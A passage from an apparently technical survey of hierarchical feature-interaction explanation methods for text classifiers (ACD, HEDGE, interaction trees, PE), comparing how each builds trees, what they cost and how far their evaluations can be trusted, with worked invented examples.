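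| very, good | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| not, good | −3.2 | −3.9 | −4.6 |

"Not" and "good" interact most strongly in every column. Of the two neighbouring pairs, "very good" joins first in the column where the third word is masked, and "not very" joins first in the others. The published algorithms use different columns.

### Growing phrases one word at a time

Singh and colleagues built the agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) algorithm on contextual decomposition. ACD keeps candidate groups in a priority queue, a list sorted by a number called the priority.

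1. Score each feature on its own and put it in the queue, with its score as its priority.
2. Take the groups with the highest priorities out of the queue and add them to the tree.
3. For each of these groups, form new candidates by adding one adjacent feature, which is the next word on either side in a text or a touching pixel in an image.
4. Put each candidate in the queue. Its priority is its own score minus the score of the group it grew from.
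5. Repeat from step 2. For sentiment classification, stop when every word is in the tree.

A threshold k decides how many groups leave the queue together. Singh and colleagues set it at 90 for text and 95 for images. In their pseudocode, k is a percentile, so 90 would select about the top tenth of the queue, but their prose describes groups "within k%" of the highest score, which read literally would select far more. For photographs, they started from blocks of 14 by 14 pixels to save computation, stopped after a set number of rounds, and then merged the remaining groups one by one. The published tree for the misclassified film review joins two long phrases. A text procedure that only adds single words can't do this, and the pseudocode has no step for it.

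Singh and colleagues call the priority an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own effect. In the invented example, adding "good" to "very" raises the score by 2.8 and adding "very" to "good" raises it by 1, although the interaction is 0.8 in both cases. A neighbouring word with a high individual score therefore moves up the queue even if it doesn't interact with any other word.

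The priority also has a sign, so the tree depends on which class the scores describe. Suppose ACD takes one group at a time and uses the v(S) values from the table. If positive scores mean praise, "good" enters first, followed by "very good", while the whole phrase has a priority of −5 and goes to the back of the queue. If positive scores mean criticism, which is the class the classifier actually predicts, every score changes sign. "Not" then enters first, followed by "not very" and the whole phrase, and "very good" never appears.

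The algorithm can use any method that scores a group of features. The code that Singh, Murdoch and Yu released lets users replace contextual decomposition with occlusion, or score a group with the rest of the input removed. The choice has a large effect on the tree. Singh and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits with five adversarial attacks, which make small changes designed to mislead a network, and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. Depending on the attack, the correlation between the two orders was 0.59 to 0.76 with contextual decomposition and 0.13 to 0.26 with occlusion. They took this as a sign that their trees capture fundamental features of an image. The result is better evidence of stability than of faithfulness, since an attack that changes the network's prediction may also change which pixels interact.

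### Cutting the text from the top

HEDGE, by Chen and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text as one span and cuts one span in two at each step until only single words remain. Before each cut, it considers every possible cutting point in every current span and picks the one where the two sides interact least.

It measures interaction with the *Shapley interaction index*, which averages the interaction of two groups over different selections of the surrounding text, much as a Shapley value averages a single feature's effect. For a cut that would divide a span into A and B,

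φ(A, B) = Σ [ |S|! (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] × [ v(S ∪ A ∪ B) − v(S ∪ A) − v(S ∪ B) + v(S) ]

P is the number of spans before the cut, and the sum runs over every set S of the other spans. At the first cut there are no other spans, so the index is the interaction of the two halves. When there is one other span, the index is the average of the halves' interaction with that span masked and their interaction with it kept, as in the middle column of the table above.

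The number of sets S doubles with each new span, so at the last cut in a twenty-word sentence there are 18 other spans and 262,144 sets. Chen and colleagues avoid this by drawing S from only two neighbouring spans, which leaves at most four sets. The shortcut assumes that distant text doesn't change how A and B interact, but a "not" at the start of a long sentence could change how two words near the end interact.

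HEDGE cuts where the signed value of φ is lowest, so a strongly negative interaction counts as weaker than zero. It measures v as the probability of the predicted class. For "not very good" that class is the unfavourable one, so the numbers in the table change sign (leaving aside the conversion from scores to probabilities). The interaction is then 4.7 across a cut after "not" and 3.8 across a cut after "very", so HEDGE separates "not very" from "good". If the classifier had predicted the favourable class with the same scores, the values would be −4.7 and −3.8, and HEDGE would have cut after "not" instead.

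### Merging neighbours by interaction benefit

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, return to merging from the bottom but allow any two neighbouring groups to join, whatever their length. Their measure, *interaction benefit*, compares what a group contributes as a unit with what its words contribute separately:

B([S]) = φ([S]) − Σ φ(a)

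φ([S]) is the Shapley value of the words of S treated as a single player, so they are either all present or all masked. Each φ(a) is the Shapley value of one word a in S, computed with the other words of S always masked. In both cases, the words outside S vary between present and masked as usual. For "very good", the Shapley value is 0.65 for the phrase, 0.15 for "very" with "good" masked, and 0.4 for "good" with "very" masked, so B = 0.65 − 0.15 − 0.4 = 0.1. For two single words, B equals the Shapley interaction index.

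The benefit of a group with two parts L and R splits into three terms:

B([S]) = B([L]) + B([R]) + B_between(L, R)

Here B_between is the benefit of combining the two parts. A single word has no interaction benefit, so applying the formula repeatedly down the tree leaves only the between terms, one for each inner node (a group with two parts below it). For the whole phrase, B is −3.9. A tree that joins "very" and "good" first divides this into 0.1 and −4.0, while one that joins "not" and "very" first divides it into −0.8 and −3.1.

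The −4.0 differs from the −4.7 in the hand-built tree because joining "not" to "very good" also changes the interaction between "very" and "good". Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects, attributing −4.7 to interactions that involve "not". The remaining 0.7 is the benefit of "very good" when "not" is excluded (0.8) minus its average benefit when "not" is sometimes present and sometimes absent (0.1).

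The algorithm doesn't simply merge the pair with the largest benefit. For neighbouring groups a and b it computes

r(a, b) = |B(a, b)| / ( |B(a, b)| + |B(left neighbour, a)| + |B(b, right neighbour)| + |φ(a)| + |φ(b)| )

and merges the pair with the highest r. In this formula B is the between term for the two groups named. The ratio favours a pair whose members interact mainly with each other over a pair whose members also interact strongly with their other neighbours or have large effects of their own. For "not very" it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 2.42 + 0.08), or 0.24, and for "very good" it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.08 + 0.33), or 0.08. This method therefore also joins "not" and "very" first.

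### Merging any two groups

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, drop the adjacency rule. They start from any existing method that scores words, and ask how much one group's score changes when the other group is removed. With A(g) for the score of group g, the interaction between groups g and h is

φ(g, h) = |A(g) − A(g with h removed)| + |A(h) − A(h with g removed)|

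At each step the algorithm merges the two groups with the highest value, wherever they are in the text. In one example, a classifier predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and both sentences mentioned a buffet. LIME gave "Buffet" in one sentence a high score, which fell sharply when "buffet" was removed from the other. The algorithm therefore merged the two words early, although they were far apart.

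Ju and colleagues built one version on leave-one-out scores and another on LIME. With leave-one-out scores, the two differences in the formula are always equal, and φ is twice the size of the interaction measured with everything else kept (the last column of the table). φ is therefore 9.2 for "not" and "good", 3 for "not" and "very", and 1.2 for "very" and "good". The tree has the same groups as the hand-built one with free merges, but the size of each interaction comes from a different set of inputs.

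The tree depends on the underlying scores, so LIME and leave-one-out can produce different trees for the same prediction. Ju and colleagues consider this more reasonable than imposing one tree on all methods, since scores from different methods mean different things. But a group in the tree can then reflect the scoring method rather than the network. If a group appears in both trees, that is somewhat better evidence that it reflects the network, although both methods depend on masking and could share its errors.

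None of the four algorithms builds the natural tree for the unfavourable verdict on "not very good", which would pair "very" with "good". ACD, HEDGE and interaction trees pair "not" with "very", and the method of Ju and colleagues pairs "not" with "good". A reader therefore can't conclude that "very" and "good" never reinforced each other just because a tree doesn't pair them. The values in this example are invented, so it can't show how often the algorithms miss such pairs with real classifiers.

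### Signed and absolute interaction

Two features can have a large negative interaction because they oppose each other or because they duplicate each other. For example, "superb" and "brilliant" are redundant if the output is 1 for either word or both, and their interaction is then −1. A rule that first merges the pair with the highest signed interaction would merge these words late, and HEDGE would separate them early.

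Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,048 artificial models whose true groups they knew. Each model took 11 yes-or-no inputs. Half the models used AND to combine the inputs within each group, so that all of them had to be on, and OR to join the groups. The other half did the reverse. Two inputs under AND have an interaction of 1, since neither does anything alone, and two under OR have an interaction of −1. The table gives the percentage of true groups that appeared in each method's tree.

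| Method | AND within groups | OR within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| Merging by highest signed interaction | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Merging by highest absolute interaction | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| HEDGE | 99.8 | 0.0 |

The signed rules found almost every group in the first half of the models and none in the second. Ignoring the sign made the results equal for both halves, but missed more than a third of the groups in each. Inputs interact both within and across groups, so a large absolute value doesn't show whether two inputs belong to the same group. Interaction trees also ignore the sign, but they compare each interaction with those around it. They recovered nearly all the groups, while random trees found 27.8 per cent on average. Interaction trees also measure the benefit of larger groups differently, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the comparison.

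Zhang and colleagues designed the test and ran the competing method themselves, and logical functions of 11 inputs are much simpler than a language classifier. The zeros are still informative because they follow directly from the sign rule rather than from an implementation detail. A text with several redundant words of praise has the same structure as an OR group.

### Greedy errors and ties

A greedy algorithm can make the best choice at one step and end up with a worse tree. Take four words in a row, A, B, C and D, with interactions of 0.9 between A and B, 1.0 between B and C, and 0.9 between C and D. An algorithm that first merges the neighbours with the strongest interaction joins B and C. Neither "A B" nor "C D" can then be a group, because each would partly overlap with "B C". A tree that grouped "A B" and "C D" would have had a total interaction of 1.8 at its lowest level instead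 of 1.0.

Small measurement errors can also change the tree. If noise lowered the middle value in this example from 1.0 to 0.85, the algorithm would pick a different pair, and every later merge could change too. Shapley values for real sentences are estimated from random samples, so some noise is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues needed at least 1,000 samples for stable values, and more for BERT than for the other networks. Ju and colleagues used LIME, whose scores also vary with the texts it samples. When they removed a group, they reused the existing samples that lacked it instead of drawing new ones. This kept the scores steady but left only about half the samples for each fit.

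Tied interactions force an arbitrary choice when a method joins two groups at a time. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever a review contains at least one of "superb", "brilliant" and "excellent". The three words are interchangeable and all three pairs have the same interaction, but the method still has to show two of the words as a pair and the third as an addition, a distinction that does not exist in the classifier. The tied value is −1 when each pair is considered alone and 0 when the third word is kept, so the leave-one-out version of Ju and colleagues would detect no interaction. A tree with three branches at one node would represent this case correctly. ACD can admit several near-equal groups at once without ranking them, but the other three methods always merge two groups or split one in two.

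*PE*, the faster method from 2024, comes with a proof that its greedy merging minimises a cost function for the whole tree. The method gives every pair of words a value e and merges the pair with the lowest e first. The cost function multiplies each pair's e by the number of words in the smallest group that contains both, and adds up the results. As printed, the proof fails in its first case, which has three words. If the three pairs have values of 1, 2 and 3, merging the pair with value 1 first gives a total of 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 17, but merging the pair with value 3 first gives 15.

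Even a valid proof would not have established faithfulness, because e does not measure interaction. It combines the fall in the predicted class's probability when both words are removed, the distance between their meanings and their depth in the sentence's grammar. Two important words with similar meanings could merge early without affecting each other.

### Bottom-up against top-down

Chen and colleagues argue that errors accumulate in bottom-up merging because a wrong early merge becomes part of every larger group built from it, and later comparisons then use a group that should not exist. Their evidence is an appendix that compares bottom-up and top-down trees for one example sentence, where they prefer the top-down tree.

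Cutting from the top has a similar problem. Two words separated by the first cut can't share a group smaller than the whole text. In "not very good", HEDGE's first cut falls between "very" and "good", which rules out the group "very good". An early mistake affects the smaller groups below it in a top-down tree and the larger groups above it in a bottom-up tree. Which is worse depends on whether a reader cares more about short phrases or about how the main parts of a text combine. If the algorithm stops early, cutting from the top will have divided the whole text into large parts, while merging from the bottom will have produced some short phrases and left most words ungrouped.

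Comparisons of complete methods don't isolate the effect of direction, because the methods also differ in how they measure interaction. Zhang and colleagues compared their bottom-up trees with HEDGE using Chen and colleagues' cohesion score, which is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the words of a tree's most important phrase are scattered at random through the rest of the sentence. The bottom-up trees scored higher on all five networks, but the margin was only 0.037 to 0.033 for BERT, compared with 0.036 to 0.004 for an LSTM.

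Ju and colleagues used AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability after the top-scored words are removed. Averaged over two BERT classifiers, the fall was 47.9 percentage points for ACD, 54.7 for HEDGE and 63.6 for their own leave-one-out version. HEDGE thus came between two bottom-up methods. *PE* repeated part of the comparison on a different set of film reviews and found HEDGE ahead of the leave-one-out version, with average falls of 11.1 and 9.0 points. These results don't support a general preference for building trees top-down or bottom-up.

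### The cost of building a tree

The computation needed to build a tree depends on how many groups the algorithm compares and how much computation each score takes. The estimates below are for a twenty-word sentence and follow from the published procedures.

| Method | Allowed step | Runs of the network for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | add one neighbour to a group | under 100 decompositions |
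| HEDGE | cut one span in two | up to about 2,700 |
| Interaction trees | merge two neighbouring groups | about 114,000 before the first merge |
| Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out | merge any two groups | 1,083, or 382 with stored outputs |
| Ju and colleagues, LIME | merge any two groups | 2,000 |

For a 20-word sentence, ACD scores the 20 single words and at most two new candidates for each of the 39 groups in a full tree. Each score takes about one run. HEDGE considers 19 cutting points at the first step, 18 at the second and so on, for a total of 190. Each cutting point requires four outputs for every set S, so up to 16 when there are two neighbouring spans. Many of these inputs recur, so an implementation that stores its outputs would need fewer runs.

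Building an interaction tree takes a lot of compute because of the sampling. Estimating one Shapley value from 1,000 samples takes about 2,000 model runs, since each sample runs the model on an input with and without the player. Each pair of words requires three such values, and a twenty-word sentence has 19 neighbouring pairs. Sharing samples between pairs would reduce the total considerably.

In the leave-one-out version of Ju and colleagues, the algorithm compares every pair of words at the first step, then compares only the newly merged group with the others at each later step. This takes (n − 1)² comparisons for n words, or 361 for a twenty-word sentence, and each comparison requires three runs of the network. Ju and colleagues estimate that recording earlier outputs saves about half the work. If the program stores every output, each comparison adds only one new input, for a total of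 382 runs. The LIME version queries the network on 2,000 sampled texts and reuses them, but has to fit about n linear models for every layer of the tree. To limit this work, Ju and colleagues stopped at ten layers, which leaves roughly half the merges in a twenty-word sentence undone.

*PE* gives measured times for Yelp reviews averaging 256 words, using BERT on a single graphics card. HEDGE took 70.3 seconds per tree, the LIME version of Ju and colleagues 20.4, their leave-one-out version 16.2 and the new method 2.2. The 2.2 seconds exclude the time spent training two matrices that the new method needs before it can build any tree. Still, taking more than a minute per explanation would rule out HEDGE for many uses, and a larger network would take longer.

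Much of this machinery is unnecessary for short inputs. Ten features form only 1,024 sets, so 1,024 runs give the complete table of v(S), which is fewer runs than interaction trees use to estimate a single Shapley value. An investigator could then compute every interaction exactly and compare all 4,862 trees that join neighbouring groups, without sampling or greedy choices.

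## Requiring groups to be adjacent

Most tree-building methods accept a group only if it is an unbroken span of text or a connected region of an image. Ju and colleagues call this adjacency rule the connecting rule. In ACD and interaction trees, it limits which merges are possible. In HEDGE, it follows from cutting spans into shorter spans. HEDGE also relies on a similar assumption when it takes the shortcut of considering only two neighbouring spans to measure an interaction.

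An interaction between distant words can affect an adjacent tree only at a group large enough to contain both. Ju and colleagues give the example of a favourable review, "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", in which they consider "courage" and "is inspiring" an important combination. The shortest span containing both "courage" and "inspiring" has nine of the sentence's eleven words. Suppose a tree forms this span by joining "courage in the face of official repression" to "is inspiring". A large interaction at that point could come from any of 14 pairs of words, or from a larger combination, and the tree doesn't show which.

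### What speaks for the rule

Adjacent groups are easier to read. "Very good" is a phrase people already use, and a tree of such phrases can be drawn above the sentence without reordering its words.

The rule also saves computation. A twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, of which only 19 are adjacent, and over a million possible groups, of which only 210 are spans. For a review of 256 words, the average length in one of the datasets used for *PE*, the first step involves 255 pairs with the rule and 32,640 without it.

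The remaining argument is that neighbouring words affect each other most, so the rule loses little. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, provide some support for this. They studied GPT-2 and BERT as the networks predicted words in Wikipedia text. They masked two context words, a and b, separately and together, and computed

interaction = ‖f(all) − f(without a) − f(without b) + f(without a and b)‖ / ‖f(all)‖

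Here f is the network's list of probabilities for the predicted word, and the double bars denote the size of such a list. In both networks, the average interaction fell steadily with the distance between the two words. Among pairs at the same distance, words with a closer grammatical connection tended to interact more. This tendency was stronger in BERT, particularly for words that were far apart.

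These averages make adjacency a reasonable rule of thumb, but a tree has to show the strongest interactions in one particular input. A 50-word passage has 49 neighbouring pairs and 1,176 others, so some of its strongest interactions may be between distant words even if the typical distant pair barely interacts. Adjacency also suits some tasks better than others. The best clues to a missing word are usually close to it, whereas a classifier that compares two sentences has to combine words from both.

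### Tasks that join distant words

Ju and colleagues object to the rule on two grounds. One is that transformers use self-attention, which relates all positions in a text in parallel, so an explanation that considers only neighbours does not match how the network works. Self-attention allows a transformer to combine distant words, but a trained one may not do so often. Singhvi and colleagues found that nearby words interact most in GPT-2 and BERT, which are both transformers.

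Their other objection is stronger because it concerns the network's task. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the buffet example, one sentence contains "has a" and the other contains "available". Ju and colleagues regard this combination as the key to the classifier's prediction that the first sentence implies the second. A span containing both expressions must cross the sentence boundary and include everything between them.

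People also explain such judgements by matching phrases across the two texts. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduces SpanEx, a dataset of these explanations. Of its 7,071 examples, 3,865 are inference problems and 3,206 are about whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. For each example, three annotators linked phrases in one text to phrases in the other and labelled each link as a synonym, an antonym or a more general term. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", an annotator would link "two women" to "two men" and "are running" to "are walking", then link single words within those phrases.

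All three SpanEx annotators marked about two thirds of the links between longer phrases, if overlapping phrases count as a match. For the shortest meaningful phrases, usually single words, they agreed on only a fifth of the links in the inference problems and a third in the fact-checking ones. SpanEx can't show how often people rely on distant words instead of neighbouring ones, because the instructions required one phrase from each text. The annotators also knew the correct answer and had to mark at least one antonym in every contradiction.

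Ray Choudhury and colleagues then tested whether networks depend on the same phrases. They removed linked phrases from the inputs of six BERT-family classifiers and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell per removed token. For the short phrases, removing the most relevant type of link (antonyms for contradictions, for instance) lowered the probability more than removing random phrases from both texts. In all but one case, the drop was also larger than when they removed one annotated phrase and a random phrase from the other text. For the longer phrases in the fact-checking examples, removing random phrases mostly had the larger effect, perhaps because the annotated phrases included irrelevant words.

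The results for short phrases suggest that these classifiers use words from both texts. They don't establish that the words interact, because Ray Choudhury and colleagues did not also remove each phrase by itself.

The adjacency rule restricts earlier explanations to neighbouring spans. Ray Choudhury and colleagues attribute this restriction to the explanations' hierarchical form, but a hierarchy can also contain groups with gaps. They use unbroken phrases themselves because they think groups of arbitrary words would mean little to readers. This suggests a compromise in which a method first forms phrases from neighbouring words and then lets phrases join at any distance. None of the tree-building methods described so far does this.

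### Comparing adjacent and free merges

Ju and colleagues tested the leave-one-out and LIME versions of their method on two BERT-base classifiers. The first labelled film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, with 91.7 per cent accuracy. The second solved inference problems from MNLI, with 83.9 per cent accuracy. They used 1,000 of the MNLI problems. For each explanation, they calculated AOPC after removing the top-scored 10 or 20 per cent of words, by either deletion or padding. The table gives the average of these four settings for each dataset, in percentage points.

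| Method | Groups allowed | SST-2 | MNLI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | single words | 38.7 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| L-Shapley | single words | 39.3 | 67.6 | 53.5 |
| LIME | single words | 48.0 | 77.1 | 62.5 |
| ACD | adjacent | 35.1 | 60.6 | 47.9 |
| HEDGE | adjacent | 39.8 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out | any | 50.5 | 76.6 | 63.6 |
| Ju and colleagues, LIME | any | 52.6 | 84.3 | 68.5 |

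L-Shapley estimates each word's Shapley value from nearby words only. Both systems that can merge non-adjacent groups scored well above ACD and HEDGE, but so did LIME, which doesn't group words. Because the methods also differ in other ways, the table alone doesn't show how much the adjacency rule lowers scores.

To isolate the rule's effect, Ju and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one part of the method and keeping the rest. They compared three versions of their leave-one-out system. The first merged the two groups with the strongest interaction anywhere in the text, the second merged the two adjacent groups with the strongest interaction, and the third merged groups at random.

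The random version controls for an advantage that any tree has over a list of words. A tree has almost twice as many scores, so it has more chances to include a set of words whose removal has a large effect. If random merges had done as well as the others, those extra chances would have been enough to explain the improvement. Random merges scored slightly above leave-one-out on SST-2 and made almost no difference on MNLI. Ju and colleagues suggest that the SST-2 texts are short enough for random groups to contain some meaningful combinations. Merging neighbours by interaction did better than random merging and leave-one-out, and free merging did better still on both datasets.

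### How much the comparison establishes

Ju and colleagues warn that AOPC tends to favour methods that score words by erasing them. Their system's leave-one-out scores measure the same kind of fall in probability as AOPC, which could inflate its lead over HEDGE or ACD. This bias alone can't explain the differences in the ablation, because all three versions use the same scores.

However, the free version has more pairs to choose from. In a twenty-word sentence, it picks from 190 pairs at its first step, while the adjacent version picks from 19. Distant pairs could therefore supply the strongest pair because there are more of them, even if they are no better than neighbouring pairs on average. A fourth version that picked the best of 19 random pairs would show whether neighbouring pairs are worse candidates or only fewer. In either case, the adjacency rule excludes groups that have a large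 effect on the output.

The experiment also tests only the lower part of each tree. The evaluation takes groups in order of their scores and skips any group with more words than remain to be removed. Removing 10 or 20 per cent of a twenty-word review means removing two or four words, so groups of five or more words are always skipped. The experiment therefore does not test whether free merging improves the larger groups, where the main parts of a text combine.

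An earlier preprint of the work, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), divided each group's score equally among its words and measured how quickly the classifiers lost accuracy as padding replaced the top-scored words. Free merging again did better than adjacent merging on both datasets, at every percentage tried. This gives some reassurance about the ablation, since the ranking stayed the same under a different way of turning the tree into a list of words to remove. Both versions used BERT and the same two tasks.

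The comparison with LIME is less stable. LIME's overall average was 56.2 in the 2022 preprint and 62.5 in 2023, although the figures for leave-one-out, L-Shapley, ACD and HEDGE did not change. The increase is probably due to a new selection rule, under which Ju and colleagues reported the best of ten runs for ordinary LIME. They did this for fairness, because they also reported only the best level of the LIME-based tree. They evaluated each level separately because the scores at different levels come from separate linear fits and are not comparable.

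The resulting 6.3-point rise in LIME's score is larger than HEDGE's lead over leave-one-out (2.2 points) and slightly larger than the LIME-based tree's lead over LIME (6.0). The leave-one-out tree now leads LIME by 1.1 points, where it would have led by 7.4 with LIME's earlier score. The levels of a tree probably differ more from one another than repeated runs of LIME do, so comparing the best level with the best run may still favour the tree.

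The leave-one-out tree's large advantage over HEDGE did not reappear in *PE*'s experiments, where HEDGE scored higher on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and was almost level on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types. On film reviews, the tree's average AOPC was 50.5 points in the original experiments but only 9.0 in the later ones, although both used BERT and removed 10 or 20 per cent of the words. The two teams must have implemented something differently, which makes it hard to rely on either set of comparisons between whole methods. The ablation is better evidence about adjacency because it changes only which groups may merge.

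### Reading groups with gaps

If a group contains the first and last words of a sentence but not the middle, its branches have to cross those of other groups in the tree. Reordering the words would remove the crossings, but the reader could no longer read the sentence in its original order. Instead of a tree, Ju and colleagues therefore print the sentence once for each merge, highlighting only the new group and its score. In the buffet example, the bottom row shows scores for single words, the row above it marks "Buffet" and "buffet" as a group, and a later row marks "has", "a" and "available".

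A complete explanation of a twenty-word sentence needs 19 such rows above the word scores. To see how a group formed, the reader has to find its parts in the lower rows. Ju and colleagues call their displays easy to read but did not test this with people, because they thought a reliable study would need to be larger than they could run. Any gain in faithfulness may therefore come with an unmeasured loss of readability.

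### Faster free merging with hyperbolic distances

*PE*, short for Poincaré Explanation, also allows groups with gaps but builds them faster. It takes its name from the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space. All points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and distances grow without limit towards its edge:

d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / [ (1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²) ] )

This geometry suits hierarchies because its shortest paths resemble paths through a tree. If two points lie 0.9 from the centre in perpendicular directions, the distance between them is 5.2 and the route through the centre is 5.9. The direct path is therefore only 12 per cent shorter, compared with 29 per cent in ordinary geometry. The difference shrinks further as the points approach the edge. In a tree it is zero, because the only route between two branches passes through the point where they meet.

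The method trains two matrices that project BERT's vectors into this space. With one matrix, texts of the same class gather around a common point. With the other, which learns from grammatically annotated sentences, a word's distance from the centre reflects its depth in the grammar, meaning how many links separate it from the sentence's main word. Both measures enter e, the value by which the method picks pairs to merge, lowest first:

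e(i, j) = −(fall in probability without i and j) + α₁ × (distance in meaning) + α₂ × (average depth in the grammar)

where α₁ and α₂ are adjustable weights. A sorted queue of pairs lets the algorithm build the hierarchy in about n² log n steps, compared with n³ for the method of Ju and colleagues.

Removing the adjacency rule this way introduces other assumptions. The formula uses each word's depth in the parse tree rather than the distance between the two words in the tree, so two shallow words from different clauses can merge early. Singhvi and colleagues' results would support using that distance instead.

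*PE* also replaces the Shapley value with the fall in probability when a word is removed from the full text. It justifies this on the grounds that a trained language model can fill in blanks, so a word's contribution with all other words present already includes its contributions with fewer present. This is doubtful when words interact. In the invented example "not very good", "good" has a Shapley value of 0.33 but a leave-one-out score of −1.8. The two measures are certain to agree only when there are no interactions, and in that case a tree is unnecessary.

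Averaged over deletion and padding, the reported fall in probability was 33.4 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 19.8 on TREC, while no competing method exceeded 14 points on the first or 11 on the second. On Yelp reviews it was 12.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the LIME-based tree. But this test ranks single words by their leave-one-out scores, their distance from the point that represents the predicted class and their depth in the grammar. The ranking doesn't use the tree's groups, so the results don't show whether merging distant words produced better groups.

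In an ablation on TREC that removed one term at a time, the leave-one-out term contributed most to the ranking. Removing both hyperbolic terms together would have left plain leave-one-out and shown how much the new geometry added.

The published examples don't settle the question either. In a favourable review that ends "lovingly dished out humor", the method first joins "out" and "humor", which are adjacent. It later adds "delightful", which leaves a gap in the group. *PE* presents this as better than the leave-one-out tree, which joins "delightful" to "stereotypes", because the words in its own group fit the favourable label. That is a judgement of plausibility, and the classifier might really have combined "delightful" with "stereotypes".

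### Larger language models

No published test appears to compare adjacent and free trees on a current large language model. Research on newer models has mostly used other kinds of explanation. *SPEX* (2025) introduces a method that searches for interactions among up to about 1,000 features without building a tree. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require a model to combine facts from different passages, the interactions the method found agreed with human annotations. This is consistent with distant interactions being important, but it doesn't show how much an adjacent tree would miss.

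*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups by hand. In its example, GPT-4o mini decides whether a restaurant suits a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer, whose preferences come later in the text, won't eat raw meat. A user first scored whole sentences, then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", which raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. Like AOPC, this score is based on removing the top-scored parts. The important phrases were in different parts of the text, but the tool scores each group separately and doesn't measure whether the groups interact.

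Boyle and colleagues say that both HEDGE and the method of Ju and colleagues struggle with long inputs. For a prompt of 1,000 words, a leave-one-out tree would need about a million model runs if any groups could merge, even with stored outputs, and about 4,000 if only adjacent groups could. Using sentences as features would make it practical to compare the two kinds of tree, since a prompt of twenty sentences would need no more runs than a sentence of twenty words.

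## What no tree can show

Letting any two features merge removes the adjacency rule but leaves nesting in place. Once a word has merged with another, it can merge with a third only as part of that pair. *Iterative Optimization and Simplification of Hierarchical Clusterings*, a 1996 paper on clustering data, illustrates the restriction with animals. A biologist can sort animals into mammals, birds and reptiles, or into carnivores, herbivores and omnivores, but a tree has to place one division beneath the other. If the tree first separates mammals, birds and reptiles, the carnivores are spread across several branches.

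Ten features form 1,023 groups, and a binary tree over those features contains only 19 of them. Of the 1,023 groups, 45 are pairs, and a tree can contain at most five of these because no feature can be in two of the tree's pairs.

### One number for many interactions

The groups missing from a tree still affect its scores. A quantity from game theory called the *Harsanyi dividend* shows how. The dividend w(S) is the part of the output v(S) that no smaller set inside S accounts for:

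w(S) = v(S) − Σ w(T), summed over every smaller set T inside S

For two words, the dividend is the ordinary interaction. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "take it easy", whose three words together mean "calm down" and contribute something that none of them contributes separately. In the invented classifier for "not very good", the dividends are −0.1 for "not very", 0.8 for "very good", −3.2 for "not good" and −1.4 for all three words.

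When a tree scores each group alone, the interaction at a node is the sum of the dividends of all sets with members on both sides. The −4.7 where "not" joins "very good" is the sum of three dividends, −0.1, −3.2 and −1.4. For the phrases "the sun" and "is shining", Zhang and colleagues list nine such sets. A node that joins p features to q features covers (2^p − 1)(2^q − 1) sets. If the root of a ten-feature tree joins two groups of five, the node's single number is the sum of 961 dividends.

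### Three models with the same tree

Three invented models illustrate what such a sum can hide. Each takes three features, a, b and c, and adds 3 to its output when a and b are both present. The "b–c model" adds 2 more when b and c are both present, the "a–c model" adds 2 more when a and c are both present, and the "three-way model" adds 2 more only when all three are present.

| Features kept | b–c model | a–c model | Three-way model |
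|---|---|---|---|
| any one alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a, c | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b, c | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The pair a and b has the largest interaction in every model, so merging by interaction joins them first. With each group scored alone, all three models produce the same tree, with scores of 0 for each feature, 3 for the pair and 5 for the whole input. Every score is exact, but the tree doesn't show the output when a is missing, which is 2 in the b–c model and 0 in the other two. Any dividends for {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} that add up to 2 would give the same scores, provided a and b still merge first.

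Scoring by removal separates these models. Removing a lowers the output by 3 in the b–c model and by 5 in the others, while removing b lowers it by 3 in the a–c model and by 5 in the others. But removal can also give different models the same tree when "or" replaces "and". Suppose three models each add 3 if a or b is present. The first adds 2 more if b or c is present, the second if a or c is present, and the third if any of the three is present. In every model, removing one feature changes nothing, removing a and b lowers the output by 3, and removing everything lowers it by 5. The three removal trees are identical, although the output for a alone is 3 in the first model and 5 in the other two.

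A removal score depends on the features that remain, so a tree scored this way doesn't show how the model responds to the complements of the groups it leaves out. Showing both the removal score and the score of the group alone at every node would be enough for any case with three features, because together they use all eight possible inputs. With n features, they use 4n − 4 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, which is 36 of 1,024 for ten features.

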